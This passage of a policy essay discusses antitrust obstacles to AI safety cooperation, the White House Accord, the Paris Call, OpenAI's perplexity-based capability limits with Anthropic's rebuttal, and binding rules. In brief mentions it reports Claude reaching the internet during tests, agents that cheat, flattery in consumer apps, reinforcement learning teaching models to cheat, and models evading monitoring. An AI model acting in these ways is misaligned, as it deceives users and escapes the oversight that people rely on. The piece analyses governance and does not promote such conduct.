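| Each decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | low, because there is no agreement |
| They share safety research, test methods or incident reports | fairly low, because a court would probably weigh the effects |
| They test each other's unreleased models | less certain |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can tell it to pause | higher, but they would have a defence |
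| They agree with each other to pause | highest, because a court might find it automatically illegal |
| They pause because a law requires it | very low |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a joint pause might work. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other companies, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once somebody has dealt with the danger and the models meet an agreed standard. To trust the scheme, each company would want firm commitments, prompt notice, outside checks and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove in court that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

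Even if a court weighed the effects of a pause, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided a case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public, which is essentially the same argument as the race to the bottom. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

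Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But the companies' lawyers may still advise against cooperating, because a company that lost an antitrust case could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't object.

Congress could reduce this risk. An existing law on joint research requires courts to weigh the effects of qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. He also suggests copying a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats.

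The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into whether to write new ones. According to Felstead, several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Guidance would reassure a cautious company, but it wouldn't bind the states.

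It is unclear how much useful cooperation the law prevents. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only released models, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. But even without legal risk, neither company would want to show its unreleased models to its closest rival.

### When an agreement helps only the companies

Defenders of strict antitrust law have good reason to distrust agreements that companies describe as safety measures. Suppose two AI companies agree to delay their next models by three months for extra testing. Each can sell its current model for three more months without worrying that the other will release a better one. Both may profit even if neither runs any extra tests, in which case customers wait longer for a product that is no safer.

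An agreement can also make products worse. The two companies in the earlier example that paid to prevent outages would have been better off agreeing to let the outages continue, and they could have presented that agreement as a common reliability standard.

Another fear is that the leading companies will write standards that keep newcomers out. Anthropic could easily afford to follow a rule that costs $50 million a year, but most start-ups could not. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in the federal law it proposed in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations) to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

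These thresholds protect competition but reduce safety somewhat. A small company that released a dangerous open model would be exempt from the rules, even though the risk of weapons misuse depends most on the least careful company.

Even Felstead, who wants AI companies to cooperate more on safety, opposes a general exemption from antitrust law. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The conditions might define the danger that starts a pause, set a date or test that ends it, and require an outsider to check that the companies use the time for safety work.

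### The White House Accord

Companies can also make similar promises to a government instead of to each other. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

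1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

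The second layer might have caught the faulty set-up that let Claude reach the internet during tests.

Companies can keep the accord's terms while doing very little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or set a single method of testing. A company that can choose its own auditor and testing method may, like a borrower choosing a credit rating agency, prefer an auditor who finds little wrong. The auditors also report to the company's board, not its customers, so the audits won't necessarily help anyone choose a safer product.

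No one can enforce the accord in court, either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Gan expected the race to continue as fast as before because the accord sets no limit on speed. At the event, Trump described AI as a contest in which "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

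The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says that turning its terms into law may eventually make sense. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he argued a single company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, gives outsiders more information. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

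ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the terms. Developers promise to tell the public what their models can do and what risks they know of, to let qualified independent experts test the models, and to have a way to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, in one public collection, and improve early warnings about serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

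The public collection may be the most useful part. Each company now describes its tests in its own way, so a bank that wants to compare how well two models resist hijacked instructions has to rely on outsiders such as Gray Swan. If the companies published comparable results, the bank could use them to choose a supplier, and a company that did well could advertise its results. This would improve competition without requiring companies to agree to slow down.

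Publishing results would help the victims of a cyberattack less than it would help customers, because the victims don't choose the model. The companies also decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and the most embarrassing results are often also the most useful to an attacker.

The Paris Call has no deadline or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he has nothing against its contents but that without enforcement "it will never work." That is too strong as a general rule, since companies did publish safety frameworks voluntarily, although they also rewrote those frameworks when they became inconvenient.

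### A common limit on capability

Neither pact limits how capable a model may become. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits until they could monitor AI well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this eight days later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: there should be limits, which can rise over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become, and developers should show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

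One reason for companies to cooperate is that common standards would let each company be careful without losing ground to its rivals, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to a similar standard.

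To set a common limit, companies need a common measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text before the company trains it further, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, predicting the next piece of text was on average as hard for GPT-3.5 as guessing among 2.7 equally likely options, and for recent models it is as hard as guessing among fewer than 2.3.

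Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. Unlike a limit on computing power, perplexity would reflect these improvements. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking personally, gives this reason for preferring perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone can't contain the risk, because companies can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, and this leaves the measure unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

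| Model | Logarithm of perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same perplexity as each other, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

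Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure. And a limit on the first stage of training would push them to do more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat, so the limit could worsen one safety problem while reducing another.

Another critic, Microsoft's AI chief, says that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score depends on the text a company tests its model on and on how the company splits that text into pieces. Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's article on OpenAI's proposal. An independent tester with a secret collection of text might solve part of this problem, if the companies gave it access to their models at that early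 stage.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add embedded auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This combination is harder to game than a single number but also harder to agree on. With five measures, a company that fails one can argue that the other four matter more.

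OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, or said who would check compliance. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki gave a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as an example of what might justify passing the first limit. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman hopes to discuss perplexity at the meetings that companies promised in the White House Accord.

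Discussing a measure is probably safe under US law. But a promise between rivals not to train models beyond a certain level resembles the joint pause that a court might find automatically illegal, so this plan may also need government support. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

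### Rules that bind everyone

A law avoids the antitrust problem and applies to companies that would never have signed an agreement. The EU's AI Act, for example, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to withdraw a model.

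California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe the risks of new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York has passed a similar law. These laws make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a promise, but the company still decides what to promise.

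SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in his reply to OpenAI that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but many of its most widely used models may not be subject to the duties that apply to each new frontier model. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks at a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and can also designate smaller models as posing such risks.

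Amodei's proposals of November 30 go further. He wants compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, embedded evaluators, and government power to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try this by itself, but for only 14 days, according to InfoCom. That is about a fifth as long as it thinks all companies should wait together. The difference is a rough sign of how much competition shortens the wait a company will accept, although Anthropic might also want to start with a short trial.

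A waiting period before companies use new AI systems internally is a good subject for a binding rule. Customers can't see internal use, so published rankings won't affect it, and a company that waits while its competitors don't will fall behind. But inspectors would need the kind of access employees have to know when the waiting period began and whether the company was keeping to it.

Some critics consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Both sides would have to decide when a model is too dangerous, and nobody has a reliable test yet.

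Rules can also fail by covering the wrong company. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule for the specialist alone made the final product less safe. In Tsoy's model, a rule for the provider alone mostly changed which company did the work. A regulator who wants safer medical chatbots may therefore need to regulate both the developer and the software firm that adapts its model.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

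No single remedy would cover all ten issues in the earlier table, because companies neglect them for different reasons:

| Why companies neglect it | Example | Remedy most likely to help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't see it | agents that cheat | published, comparable test results | companies may train for the test |
| Buyers like the worse version | flattery in consumer apps | perhaps a binding standard | nobody has a clear definition of too much flattery |
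| Rivals get much of the benefit | ways to detect deception | shared or publicly funded research | some companies will take without contributing |
| A company that acts alone falls behind | waiting before internal use | a checked agreement or a compulsory wait | antitrust law for the agreement, secrecy for both |
| The victims aren't customers | safeguards against malware | a binding minimum, backed by liability | open models and foreign developers |
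| One careless company can cause the disaster | loss of control | binding rules in every country with a frontier developer | governments would have to agree |

Competition already gives companies good reasons to improve uptime and task accuracy, so neither is included here. An agreement between rivals on either would probably do harm.

The last row is the hardest to achieve. Trump has used the danger that China will catch up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei instead concludes that the US should block sales of advanced chips to China so that American companies have time to be careful. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind, so a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up about a third to a half of the American lead. But the same estimate suggests that the gap would be about twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. If they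 do rely on that work, they would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did, and the wait would use up less of the lead than those figures imply.
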